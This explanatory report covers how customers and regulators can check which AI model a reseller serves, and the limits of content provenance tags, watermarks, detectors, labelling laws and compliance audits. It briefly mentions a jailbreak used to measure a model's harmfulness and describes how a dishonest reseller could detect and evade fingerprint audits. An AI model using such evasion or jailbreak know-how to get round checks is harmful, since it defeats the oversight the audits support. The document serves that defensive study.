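Ordinary benchmarks can fail in the opposite way, by missing a substitute. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B directly on a set of difficult science questions, it scored 42.93%, compared with 44.61% for the real GPT-4o-mini. A customer who used those questions as a check would not have noticed the substitution. On competition mathematics, however, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%.

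Safety research can be distorted as well. In one test, the researchers used a known trick to get Gemini-2.5-flash to answer harmful requests, and rated the harmfulness of its replies from 0 to 1. Replies from the official service scored 0.90, and those from the resellers scored about 0.67. A study that used a reseller would have made Google's model look safer than it was.

Some resellers now display "model verification passed" badges. Unless customers can repeat the check, the badge is just another claim by the seller.

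### Distributional fingerprint auditing

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, describe a cheaper test that customers could run themselves. If someone repeatedly asks a language model to pick a random number or colour, it will favour some answers over others, and different models have different favourites. *Distributional fingerprint auditing*, which they published in October 2026, compares these habits:

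1. The auditor writes five questions, each with a short list of allowed answers.
2. She asks each question 1,000 times at a trusted endpoint, usually the developer's official service, and stores the counts as the model's fingerprint.
3. She asks each question 50 times at the reseller's endpoint. A program sorts the answers into categories, including one for invalid answers.
4. For each question, a statistical test compares the two sets of counts.
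5. A formula combines the five results into one.

Suppose one question asks for a colour. The official model answers blue 600 times, green 300 times and red 100 times. The reseller's model answers blue 22 times, green 15 times and red 13 times. If both were the same model, the combined counts suggest that the reseller's 50 answers should include about 30 blues, 15 greens and 5 reds. The chi-squared test measures the total gap between the observed and expected counts:

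χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected,

where the sum covers every answer at both endpoints. Here it comes to about 13.4. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least this large if both endpoints run the same model in the same way, and in this case it is about 0.001.

The other four questions may reveal nothing, because two models can happen to share a favourite number. Suppose their p-values are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The plain average of all five is 0.36, which would hide the suspicious result. Miao and colleagues instead use the *Cauchy combination*, which transforms each p-value before averaging:

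T = average of tan((0.5 − p)π).

| p-value | tan((0.5 − p)π) |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 318.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.32 |

The average, T, is about 63.8. To turn it back into a p-value, the auditor computes

p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π,

which gives about 0.005. The transformation turns a very small p-value into a huge number, so one revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones. The formula also copes fairly well when the five results are not independent, for example because the same overloaded server handled all the requests.

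Miao and colleagues tested the method on 16 current models. They paired each model, as the advertised one, with each of the other 15 as its secret replacement, which gives 240 pairs. They ran 1,000 audits of 250 requests each for every pair. The average combined p-value was between 0.001 and 0.0001 for most pairs and about 0.005 for the hardest pair. Genuine models averaged about 0.5 to 0.6.

The researchers calculated the method's cost for four of the models. One audit cost $0.003 to $0.048, and the reusable reference fingerprint cost $0.06 to $0.96. For those four models, the method was right more than 99.5% of the time. That figure is a poor measure of false alarms because it averages results for 15 substitutes and only one genuine model. A method that caught every substitute but wrongly flagged 5% of honest sellers would score 99.7%.

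At the threshold Miao and colleagues used, the method should wrongly flag about one in 20 honest sellers. A customer who audited an honest reseller every day would get about 18 false alarms a year. Customers should therefore repeat an audit that raises an alarm before accusing the seller, which costs little at these prices.

The stored fingerprints can also help identify the substitute and estimate how often the reseller uses it. If the advertised model picks blue 60% of the time, a suspected substitute picks it 20%, and the reseller's endpoint picks it 50%, about a quarter of the requests are probably going to the substitute. Miao and colleagues fit the answers to all five questions at once. In simulations where half the requests went to a substitute, estimates from 250 requests were typically off by about six percentage points.

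### What the fingerprints miss

The auditor needs a reference that she trusts. When she checks a reseller, the developer's official service can provide one, but this doesn't help the developer's own customers. If OpenAI changes a model, the official fingerprint changes with it, and a reseller that passes on the changed model will still match. Safety testers could store a fingerprint on the day of the test, so that anyone could compare it with the service months later.

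A harmless change of settings can also look like a substitution. Miao and colleagues tried up to 26 changes on each of four models without replacing the model. After minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of its audits, but some of these changes often made the other three models fail. After moderate changes, such as a request for lowercase answers, DeepSeek's model passed at most 1% of its audits. But some changes that the researchers classed as large never made Claude or DeepSeek's model fail.

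Other identity tests have the same weakness. *KBF* (2026), which tests models with questions at the edge of their knowledge, reports that it caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and wrongly flagged none of 16 genuine models. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) then tried that method and five others on services for programmers that honestly ran Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations. Every method wrongly flagged the service in at least one configuration. The knowledge-based test did so in 67.5% of audits when the service used one of the model's standard reasoning settings, and three of the other methods flagged every honest service with reasoning switched off.

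Asking more questions makes false accusations more common, because a larger sample detects harmless differences more reliably. When Lu and colleagues compared services with only a single reference configuration, an average of 23.7% of audits produced false accusations. With four times as much testing, the rate rose to 37.0%.

The researchers' remedy is to make the provider's claim more specific by listing every configuration it may use. The auditor collects reference answers for each configuration and rejects the claim only if no single one explains all the evidence. By the researchers' own measurements, this cut false accusations for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.6% to 1.4%. The auditor has more work to do before the first audit. The provider has to say in advance what it may change, which would be useful to customers even if nobody ran the test.

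Distributional fingerprint auditing would probably miss a reseller that secretly switched off reasoning for all users, which is the suspected cause of Gemini-2.5-flash's collapse on MedQA. The audit's queries set reasoning to off, or as low as the service allows, so the reseller's answers would match the reference.

A dishonest reseller could also recognise the audit, because few customers ask for a random colour 50 times in a row. It could then send the test questions to the real model and everyone else's requests to the substitute. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest spreading the questions over different accounts and locations so that they blend in with ordinary traffic. They would also publish one set of questions and keep another secret, changing the secret set over time. A service that matched the real model on the public questions but not on the secret ones might have adapted to the test.

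### Attested serving

A provider can give better evidence of which model it runs than the model's answers about its favourite colours by running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), as in the sealed evaluations described earlier. Before loading the model, the serving software checks that the hash of the weights matches the one the safety testers published with their results. The main processor and the AI chip each sign a report of what they are running, and the customer's program compares these reports with the versions it expects.

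*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working system that checks hashes this way for the model's configuration files as well as its weights. In the *Attestable Audit* (2026) design, the server adds the hash of the loaded weights to the signed report, and customers look up the test results for that hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also covers the system prompt, so the provider couldn't quietly add an instruction to be less cautious.

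A signature is much weaker evidence without the hardware report. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed receipts that can expose a middleman who alters requests or answers, but they don't prove which weights produced an answer or rule out a hidden prompt.

Estimates of how much performance is lost to attested serving vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss of output on Nvidia's H100 chip. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found losses of 15.0% for one model and 17.5% for another on the same type of chip, so a provider would need 17.7% or 21.1% more hardware to make up the difference. Customers also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *EnclaveX*, measured an overhead of 35% to 63% on the newer H200, using a small model and short texts. The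 overhead was lowest when the chip handled many requests at once.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. The AI chip calculates as fast in its sealed mode as outside it, but every command it receives passes through an encrypted channel, which adds at least 12 microseconds. In the paper's simulation of a language model, producing one word for each of eight users takes about 181 commands. Sealed mode made this step take 2.4 times as long when the program sent the commands separately, but only 4% longer when it bundled them.

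Two researchers at Confidential.ai, a company with a commercial interest in sealed systems, measured a performance loss of about 1% to 3% on Nvidia's B200 chips with well-configured software, compared with 30% to 40% with standard software. Their tests included a 229-billion-parameter model spread over as many as eight chips, so the one-chip limit that held back sealed evaluations in 2025 no longer applies. They did not measure the overhead of attestation itself or of starting the sealed system.

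Even a 63% overhead is small compared with that of FlashProve, the zero-knowledge system described earlier. Song's sampled proofs, which also commit the provider to its hidden prompts and settings, take less computation than FlashProve's, but a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took seven and a half minutes on a graphics chip.

Song points out that customers of an attested service have to trust the chip maker and also rely on the chip to resist *side-channel attacks*, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Schambach and colleagues did not design their system to withstand these attacks. They warn that in a standard setup, a cloud administrator can open a command session inside the sealed machine and reach sensitive data, so their system gives the decryption keys only to the approved program. The speed tests don't establish whether the protection works.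 Asad and Grunseid assume it does, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a security feature, switched off.

Attested serving also requires the provider's cooperation, which a dishonest reseller is unlikely to offer. Customers can already run fingerprint tests without it, so Ristea and Mavroudis recommend those tests for routine monitoring and attestation for decisions where a provider might want to hide a change. A regulator could require attestation from the providers it licenses or buys from. If a reseller then failed to pass on the signed reports, its customers would have reason to be suspicious.

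Even an honest provider has to update its software, and any change to the attested software, even a driver fix, produces a different report. Customers who rejected every unfamiliar report might be cut off several times a month for no good reason. The provider and the safety testers therefore need to publish a list of acceptable versions for everything except the parts they agree the test result depends on, such as the weights, the system prompt and the filters. The bank could then rely on the 97% refusal rate until the hash of one of those parts changed, and then somebody would have to run the test again.

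## Provenance tags on images, video and other content

Attested serving can show a customer which model produced an answer, but most people come across AI output later, as an image or video in a social media feed. They usually depend on a *provenance tag* to find out where it came from. This is data attached to a file that records its origin and what people or programs have done to it. The most elaborate tags, Content Credentials, follow a free standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to a guide from IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft add these credentials to content that their AI tools make, and several manufacturers sell cameras that add them to photographs.

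### How a Content Credential works

Wersényi and Koech (2026), in *Content Credentials*, describe the parts of a credential. Suppose an AI image generator makes a picture of a flooded street. It attaches the credential as follows:

1. The program writes *assertions*, which are statements about the file, such as that an AI model created it.
2. It computes a hash of the picture and stores the hash in another assertion, which binds the credential to this picture.
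3. It ties all the assertions together in a *claim* and signs the claim with its private key.
4. A separate timestamp service confirms the date of the signature.
5. The program packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a *manifest*, and usually embeds this in the file.

If someone later crops the picture in an editing program that supports the standard, the program adds its own manifest, so the file contains a history of its edits.

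To check the credential, another program recomputes the hash, tests the signature and looks for the signer on C2PA's Trust List. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) gives three possible results for a file that nobody has tampered with:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Trusted | The signature and hash are correct, and the signer is on the Trust List |
| Valid | The signature and hash are correct, but the signer may not be on the list |
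| No Content Credentials found | The tool that made the file never added any, or something removed them |

The difference between "valid" and "trusted" matters because anyone can create a key and sign a file with it. To get on the list, a company must put its product through C2PA's conformance programme, which tests whether the product follows the standard and meets security requirements. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and others were waiting.

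### What a valid credential proves

A trusted result shows that someone with a listed key signed the credential and that the file has not changed since. The assertions in the credential can still be false, and the program that checks the credential never analyses the picture. A photographer could stage a scene or photograph a good print of an AI-made picture, and the camera would correctly record that it had taken a photograph. The credential also doesn't cover a false caption beside the picture on a website. The timestamp can, though, expose someone who presents an old photograph as new.

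The signer is usually a product rather than a person. Under the conformance programme, only tools can sign the main credential. A credential signed by an editing program therefore shows which program exported the file, but not who was using it. A newspaper that wants to vouch for a picture can add an identity statement, which it signs with a second certificate. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose, but does not judge whether their content is true.

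An AI company's signed statement that its model made a picture is stronger evidence than most declarations, because the company was in a position to know and has little reason to lie. But it can still mislead. Someone could try to discredit a genuine photograph by having an AI tool make a trivial edit to it. The full credential would describe the edit, but a platform that shows only a short "AI" label would cast doubt on the whole picture.

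### The Nikon certificates

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in an update on 27 August 2025, saying it wanted to protect people from falsified images. Photographers could request a digital certificate and load it into the camera, which then signed their pictures.

Within about a week, a photographer who goes by Horshack found a flaw involving multiple exposures, a camera feature that combines several pictures into one. The flaw let the camera put a valid signature on a misleading image.

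Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. In a notice reprinted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), it apologised and promised an update once it had a remedy. Images that cameras had already signed would still pass a check despite the suspension. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* (2025) reports that Nikon then told registered users it would revoke the certificates it had issued. According to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, the revocation covered every certificate from the launch to the suspension. Nikon told photographers that the credentials on those images no longer proved their origin, which left them without that proof even for genuine images.

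Revocation also works only if the verification program checks for it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the available tools did not do so by default. When Horshack forced them to, his misleading images failed verification. He asked the developers of one tool to change the default, and said that Nikon had done everything it could. According to Nikon's manual, the camera itself also continues to display a revoked certificate as valid if it has not connected to the company's online service since the revocation.

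### Why a missing tag proves almost nothing

Many cameras and AI tools never add credentials, and much ordinary software removes them. A screenshot is a new file without the original's credential. Websites often strip this data when they resize pictures. LinkedIn displays credentials but removes them from the image it shows, so a user who downloads the image can't check it independently. IPTC describes the data as removable by design, because making it permanent could break other software and reduce users' control over their files.

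Credentials are also very rare. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) presents a crawl of images from websites, many of them news sites in Africa and Asia. The run of 1 July 2026 found credentials on 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%), compared with 0.09% in the first of the four runs, on 19 May. Four of the 15 images were on IPTC's own website. Thirteen credentials passed the check, one belonged to an image that had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate. The signers were OpenAI, IPTC, Adobe and Canva, none of which is a camera maker.

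A missing tag reveals little about whether a picture is AI-made. Suppose 10% of the pictures on a platform are AI-made, a third of those still have a readable tag, and no genuine photograph is tagged as AI-made. Out of one million pictures, about 66,700 would be AI-made but untagged, and 900,000 would be genuine. An untagged picture would therefore have about a 7% chance of being AI-made, compared with 10% for a picture chosen at random.

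C2PA nevertheless advises people to be cautious about files without credentials, and IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be reason enough for doubt. That could make sense if nearly every camera and publisher used the system, but more than 99% of the images in the July crawl would have been suspect by that standard.

### Two audits of platform labels

Platforms can use provenance tags to label AI-made posts automatically, and the largest ones have promised to do so. In October 2025, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, tested them by publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% of images. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made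 with the tool in its own app. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC (2026) explains many of the remaining failures. OpenAI and Google put their AI statements in Content Credentials, but follow different versions of the standard. Meta instead uses an IPTC field in the picture's ordinary metadata. A platform that checks only one of these places misses AI statements stored elsewhere.

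| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What IPTC found |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Recognised files from Google and OpenAI, but not Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Recognised files from OpenAI and Meta, but not Google |
| YouTube | About half | Recognised all of OpenAI's files, but not Meta's images |
| TikTok | About a third | Did not recognise Meta's images |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Appears to read the ordinary metadata field, but not Content Credentials |

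LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two companies out of three, which would explain their scores of 67% if Indicator used similar numbers of files from each company. These errors look easy to fix. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the statement in both places. Some platforms may also have chosen not to show what they find. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read Content Credentials but sometimes use them only internally.

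Indicator's method tests whether labels match the actual content, because the auditor made the files and knew the right answer for each. But both audits used only AI-made content, so a platform that put an "AI" label on every post would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how often platforms mislabel genuine photographs. The test content also came from well-known tools whose makers have promised to tag their output. A person who set out to deceive would probably choose a tool that adds no tag, or remove the tag.

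### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. The AI tool changes many pixels slightly, in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can find. A good watermark can survive cropping, colour changes and screenshots. Watermarks can hold only a little data, so the detector may use the watermark as a reference number to retrieve the full credential from a database. Google applies its SynthID watermark alongside Content Credentials to images from its Gemini model, and OpenAI has announced that it will do the same with its own content.

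C2PA acknowledges that people can sometimes remove watermarks, or fake them on content that never had one. IPTC explains that companies keep their methods secret because anyone who knows how a watermark works can more easily defeat it. Because Adobe has made its TrustMark system public, the system doesn't protect against a determined forger, though it is still useful when metadata is lost by accident. Secrecy also forces outsiders to trust the company's detector. But a public detector helps forgers too, because they can test whether they have removed the mark.

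Since each company has its own watermark, someone with an unfamiliar picture may have to try many detectors. If none of them finds anything, the picture could still come from a tool that adds no watermark.

### Matching against a stored record

A company can also keep a record of what its tool made. It computes a *content fingerprint* from the picture's appearance and stores it in a database with the credential. Unlike a hash, a content fingerprint changes only slightly when someone resizes the picture. C2PA compares the method to apps that recognise a song from a short sample. The file doesn't need to contain a tag that a forger could remove.

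A match is never certain, however, and false matches become more likely as the database grows. If a database holds one billion pictures, and an unrelated picture has a one in ten billion chance of matching any given picture in it, nearly 10% of searches for pictures that aren't in the database would return a false match. IPTC suggests storing a small copy of each original so that a person can compare the two. This catches most such errors, but someone has to pay for the database and the comparisons, and the database becomes a record of everything the tool's users have made.

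### Forensic detectors

Tags, watermarks and stored records only work if someone added or saved them when the content was made. A *forensic detector* examines the content itself for signs of AI generation, such as statistical patterns in the pixels. It is the only one of these methods that could catch a picture from a tool that leaves no tag, watermark or record, but it is also the least dependable. Wersényi and Koech point out that detectors have to catch up every time image generators improve.

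Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes on a large platform. Suppose users upload one million pictures, of which 10% are AI-made, and the detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of genuine pictures. These are invented rates for illustration, and a real detector could do much worse:

| | AI-made | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95,000 | 18,000 |
| Not flagged | 5,000 | 882,000 |
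| Total | 100,000 | 900,000 |

The detector raises 113,000 flags, of which 84% are right. The other 18,000 are accusations against people who uploaded genuine pictures. Checking every flag for two minutes would take a reviewer almost 3,800 hours, and the reviewer might also be unable to tell which pictures are genuine.

A smaller share of the detector's flags are correct when AI-made pictures are rarer. If they are 1% of uploads, the same detector raises 9,500 correct flags and 19,800 false ones, so only about a third are right. The same problem arises when a platform labels every tagged picture as AI-made and runs the detector on the rest. Suppose tags identify 90,000 of the 100,000 AI-made pictures. Among the remaining 910,000 pictures, the detector raises 9,500 correct flags and 18,000 false ones, so only about 35% are right. Better tagging would reduce the number of AI-made pictures that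 are missed, but it would also make a flag on an untagged picture much weaker evidence. A platform could reasonably use such a flag to decide which pictures to examine, but not to label them automatically.

### What the laws require

Several governments now require AI labels. The duties differ in who has them and in whether anyone tests more than the presence of a tag:

| Rule | Main duty | What it tests |
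|---|---|---|
| EU, AI companies | Mark output so that software can detect it | Whether the mark is present and works |
| EU, organisations that use AI | Label deepfakes and some published text | Whether the label is correct, if an authority investigates |
| California, AI companies | Embed a hidden disclosure and offer a free tool to read it | Whether the disclosure is present and readable |
| California, large platforms (from 2027) | Find provenance data and show it to users | Whether a tag is present |
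| China, platforms | Read hidden tags, and also label content that users declare or the platform suspects | Mainly the tag, with some testing of content |
| India, large social media platforms | Ask uploaders whether content is synthetic and verify the answer | Whether the declaration is correct |

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies can sign voluntarily, says no single technique is yet good enough for most content. It therefore calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on images, audio and video. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text is exempt. According to another IPTC (2026) analysis, signatories must also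 keep existing marks on content that their systems transform, where feasible, and offer the public a free way to detect their own marks. By 2 February 2027 they need a shared method for identifying which company's detector to use.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, and the European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show that their own methods are adequate.

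A European authority can properly test an AI company's marks by generating a few hundred images, cropping some, taking screenshots of others, and checking whether the company's detector still recognises them. The code does not make this routine, because companies can rely on their own documented tests, subject to review by the authorities, until recognised benchmarks exist. It also leaves forensic detection optional because, as the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) explains, the technology is not mature enough to meet the Act's standards.

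The largest gap is at the platforms. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), a platform that merely distributes other people's AI-made content has no duty to label it under the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines do encourage platforms to help with labels. Slaughter and May consider it unclear who would be liable if a forger strips the marks from a deepfake and it spreads on social media.

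From 1 January 2027, California requires large platforms to detect whether content has certain provenance data, tell users about it and let them inspect it, LexBlog reports. This would address many of the failures that Indicator found. But the duty covers only data already in the file, so a platform can comply fully while showing no label on an AI-made video whose tag someone has removed.

Senate Bill 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026, changed California's rules for AI companies. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the rules used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users and now cover any generative system that is publicly accessible in the state, with a few exceptions. The hidden disclosure in images, video and audio has to name the company and the system, give the date, and be extremely hard to remove,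 as far as technically feasible. Companies must also now offer a "disclosure verification tool" instead of an "AI detection tool". The new name is more accurate, because a tool that looks for a company's own disclosures can't tell whether unmarked content is AI-made.

Websites that host AI models for download have a weaker duty. From January 2027 they must not "knowingly" offer a generative system that fails to place the required disclosures, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A host that never runs the models may not know whether they place them. TechInformed, writing before Senate Bill 1000 passed, put the penalty for AI companies, large platforms and camera makers at $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. One continuing violation would cost about $150,000 a month, a small sum for a large platform.

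China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require platforms to check for a hidden tag and add a visible label if they find the tag. If there is no tag but the uploader declares the content to be AI-made, or the platform finds other traces of AI, the platform must label the content as possibly or probably synthetic. These graded labels at least show users how strong the evidence is. India's rules of February 2026 are stricter as written, because they require large platforms to use technical measures to verify uploaders' declarations. But when an uploader lies and the file has no tag or watermark, the platform has to rely on forensic detection, with the errors described above.

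Any of these governments could measure how accurate the labels are by repeating Indicator's audit with genuine photographs included. With 1,000 AI-made files and 1,000 genuine ones, an auditor could estimate how often a platform fails to label AI-made files and how often it labels genuine ones as AI-made, each to within about three percentage points. If making, posting and checking each file took three minutes, the audit would take 100 hours and cost about $5,000 at $50 an hour. The auditor would not need access to the platform's systems. The auditor should remove the tags from some of the files, because a test with only intact tags would mostly measure how well the platform reads tags.

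### Costs, privacy and honest files without tags

Platforms can read tags at little cost with free software, but publishers pay more to add them. IPTC estimates that the certificate for a publisher's identity statement costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars or euros a year, and expects most of a publisher's costs to come from fitting the signing system into the newsroom's work. A publisher whose website makes several sizes of each picture has to sign each size, and may have to reconfigure the software that delivers the pictures so that it doesn't strip the credentials.

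Privacy is a more serious objection. A credential can record where and when someone took a picture, which could endanger a person who films police violence. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, complained that the measure on signed metadata in the second draft of the EU's code did not address privacy, and that data protection law alone would not settle which metadata counts as personal. Under the final version, companies that add richer metadata are to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or a user asks for it. California generally forbids verification tools from displaying personal information without the person's consent.

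The C2PA standard allows people to redact sensitive details, but few tools support this well. IPTC therefore advises newsrooms to strip all earlier credentials from a picture before publication and sign a new credential containing only the facts they will vouch for. This protects the photographer, but readers can no longer check the camera's signature and have to trust the newsroom instead.

Most honest people have no provenance credential for their pictures. A witness with an old phone can't produce one, and neither can the owner of a family photograph from 1985. If platforms ranked pictures without credentials lower or marked them as suspicious, they would penalise these people, while someone who staged a scene and shot it with a new camera would pass. Platforms can avoid this by showing users what a credential contains when there is one and making no claim about pictures without one. But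 they will then present an AI-made picture that has no credential the same way as the witness's photograph.

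## Compliance certificates, safety frameworks and outside audits

Customers also must decide whether to trust the company behind a model. Few can inspect a supplier's servers, so they ask for a certificate. In the United States this is usually a *SOC 2 report*, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's *controls*, meaning safeguards such as limits on who can log in to a server. Large businesses expect nearly every technology supplier to have a SOC 2 report.

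A Type I SOC 2 report covers the design of a company's controls as of a single date. A Type II report covers whether those controls worked over a period, usually several months. To test this, the auditor might pick 25 former employees at random and check that the company closed each one's account. An honest SOC 2 report therefore records a content check, but a customer who only confirms that the supplier has a report is checking a label. Jeff Brown, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), says that a Type II report was never a guarantee of security. The auditor attests only that selected controls worked during a limited period.

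### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar certificates. Investors valued it at $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (The Tech, 2026). In *Delve* (March 2026), DeepDelver, an anonymous writer whose employer had been a client, accused the company of faking compliance.

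According to DeepDelver, the software supplied ready-made evidence that clients could accept with a click, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. Delve allegedly also wrote the auditors' conclusions, and audit firms signed them without doing their own tests. Professional rules require auditors to design their own tests and reach their own conclusions. The employer's public "trust page", which listed its security measures, was ready to publish before the employer had done any work. The page mentioned a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, but DeepDelver says nobody carried one out.

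Much of the evidence comes from a Google spreadsheet of client reports that Delve allegedly left open to the public. According to IANS, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical passages, with the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions were word-for-word identical in all 259 Type II reports, including a sentence with a missing word.

Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it does not issue reports. It says its software gives auditors access to the evidence and clients a draft report to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final version. Delve attributes the similarities to standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, and its founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign".

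Templates could explain much of the identical text. Favourable reports normally share a lot of wording, and a repeated mistake shows only that the reports came from the same source. Delve says a draft exists before the auditors test anything, so the identical text can't show whether they later tested the controls, or whether they would have changed the draft if a control had failed. A more damaging allegation is that some conclusions were written before the observation period ended, when nobody could yet know whether the controls had worked throughout. Delve could still reply that these were unsigned drafts. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence, because they should record what each auditor tested and when.

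Clients can also check for themselves. IANS suggests picking five to ten controls at random and confirming that the evidence for them exists. DeepDelver claims that more than half of the measures on the employer's trust page were not in place. If half the entries on a long list are false, checking five at random gives about a 97% chance of finding at least one of them.

DeepDelver is not a neutral witness, and admits that the employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. The admission makes the account somewhat more credible. It may also help explain why such a practice could last, since a client that wants a certificate quickly has little reason to complain about an easy audit. The low price might also have been a warning. Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then came down to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration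 test. Even if the entire $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, the rate would have been $30 an hour.

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. For *Doomsday for Delve*, a Gazetteer SF reporter contacted the 11 clients named in the article, and none of the handful that replied stood by the company. The replies show that clients lost confidence in Delve, but the fraud accusations are still only allegations, because none of these accounts cites a court ruling or a regulator's finding.

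Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warned that firms were often signing such reports within days or weeks, and that an auditor's independence could be questioned if the platform that refers clients also promises them favourable outcomes. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has told peer reviewers, who inspect other accounting firms' work, to look for risks in SOC 2 audits. According to CertPro, the AICPA planned to expand its oversight of those reviews from 1 June 2026.

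### The LiteLLM breach

LiteLLM, one of Delve's clients, had a serious security breach in the same month. The company makes an *AI gateway*, software that lets other programs use models from many providers. It obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates through Delve, according to Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*.

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes and contained code that appeared designed to steal passwords and keys from users' computers. The company believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it ran while preparing new releases. *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, explains that the company had not fixed which version of Trivy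 to use, so a compromised version could run. Trivy shared an environment with the release process, where LiteLLM stored long-lived publishing passwords, so the attackers could obtain them.

None of this shows that the certificate was false or that it caused the breach. Attackers can break into a company that has a sound SOC 2 report, and an honest auditor might not have examined how LiteLLM stored its publishing passwords.

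LiteLLM then did its own content check by downloading its 20 previous PyPI releases and comparing each with the public source code. All of them matched. The same comparison would have exposed the two malicious versions, because the attackers uploaded them directly to PyPI without changing the main source code.

### What the safety laws require

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, also hold SOC 2 and ISO certificates. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that outside checks cover how these companies are governed or whether they follow their own safety frameworks. In these documents, developers state which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them.

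California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all require such a framework:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Framework | Publish it and review it every year | Publish it | Give it to the AI Office, and publish a summary where needed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
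| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act |
| Outside review | Not required, but developers must disclose any they use | Not required | Outside evaluators must test the riskiest models, with exceptions |

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act imposes the underlying duties on every provider of a model with systemic risk. A provider that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it meets them. The Code lets a signatory do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find anyone qualified.

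Both American laws penalise false statements. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their frameworks, but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by the framework duty, with revenue of just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

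### Whether a developer follows its framework

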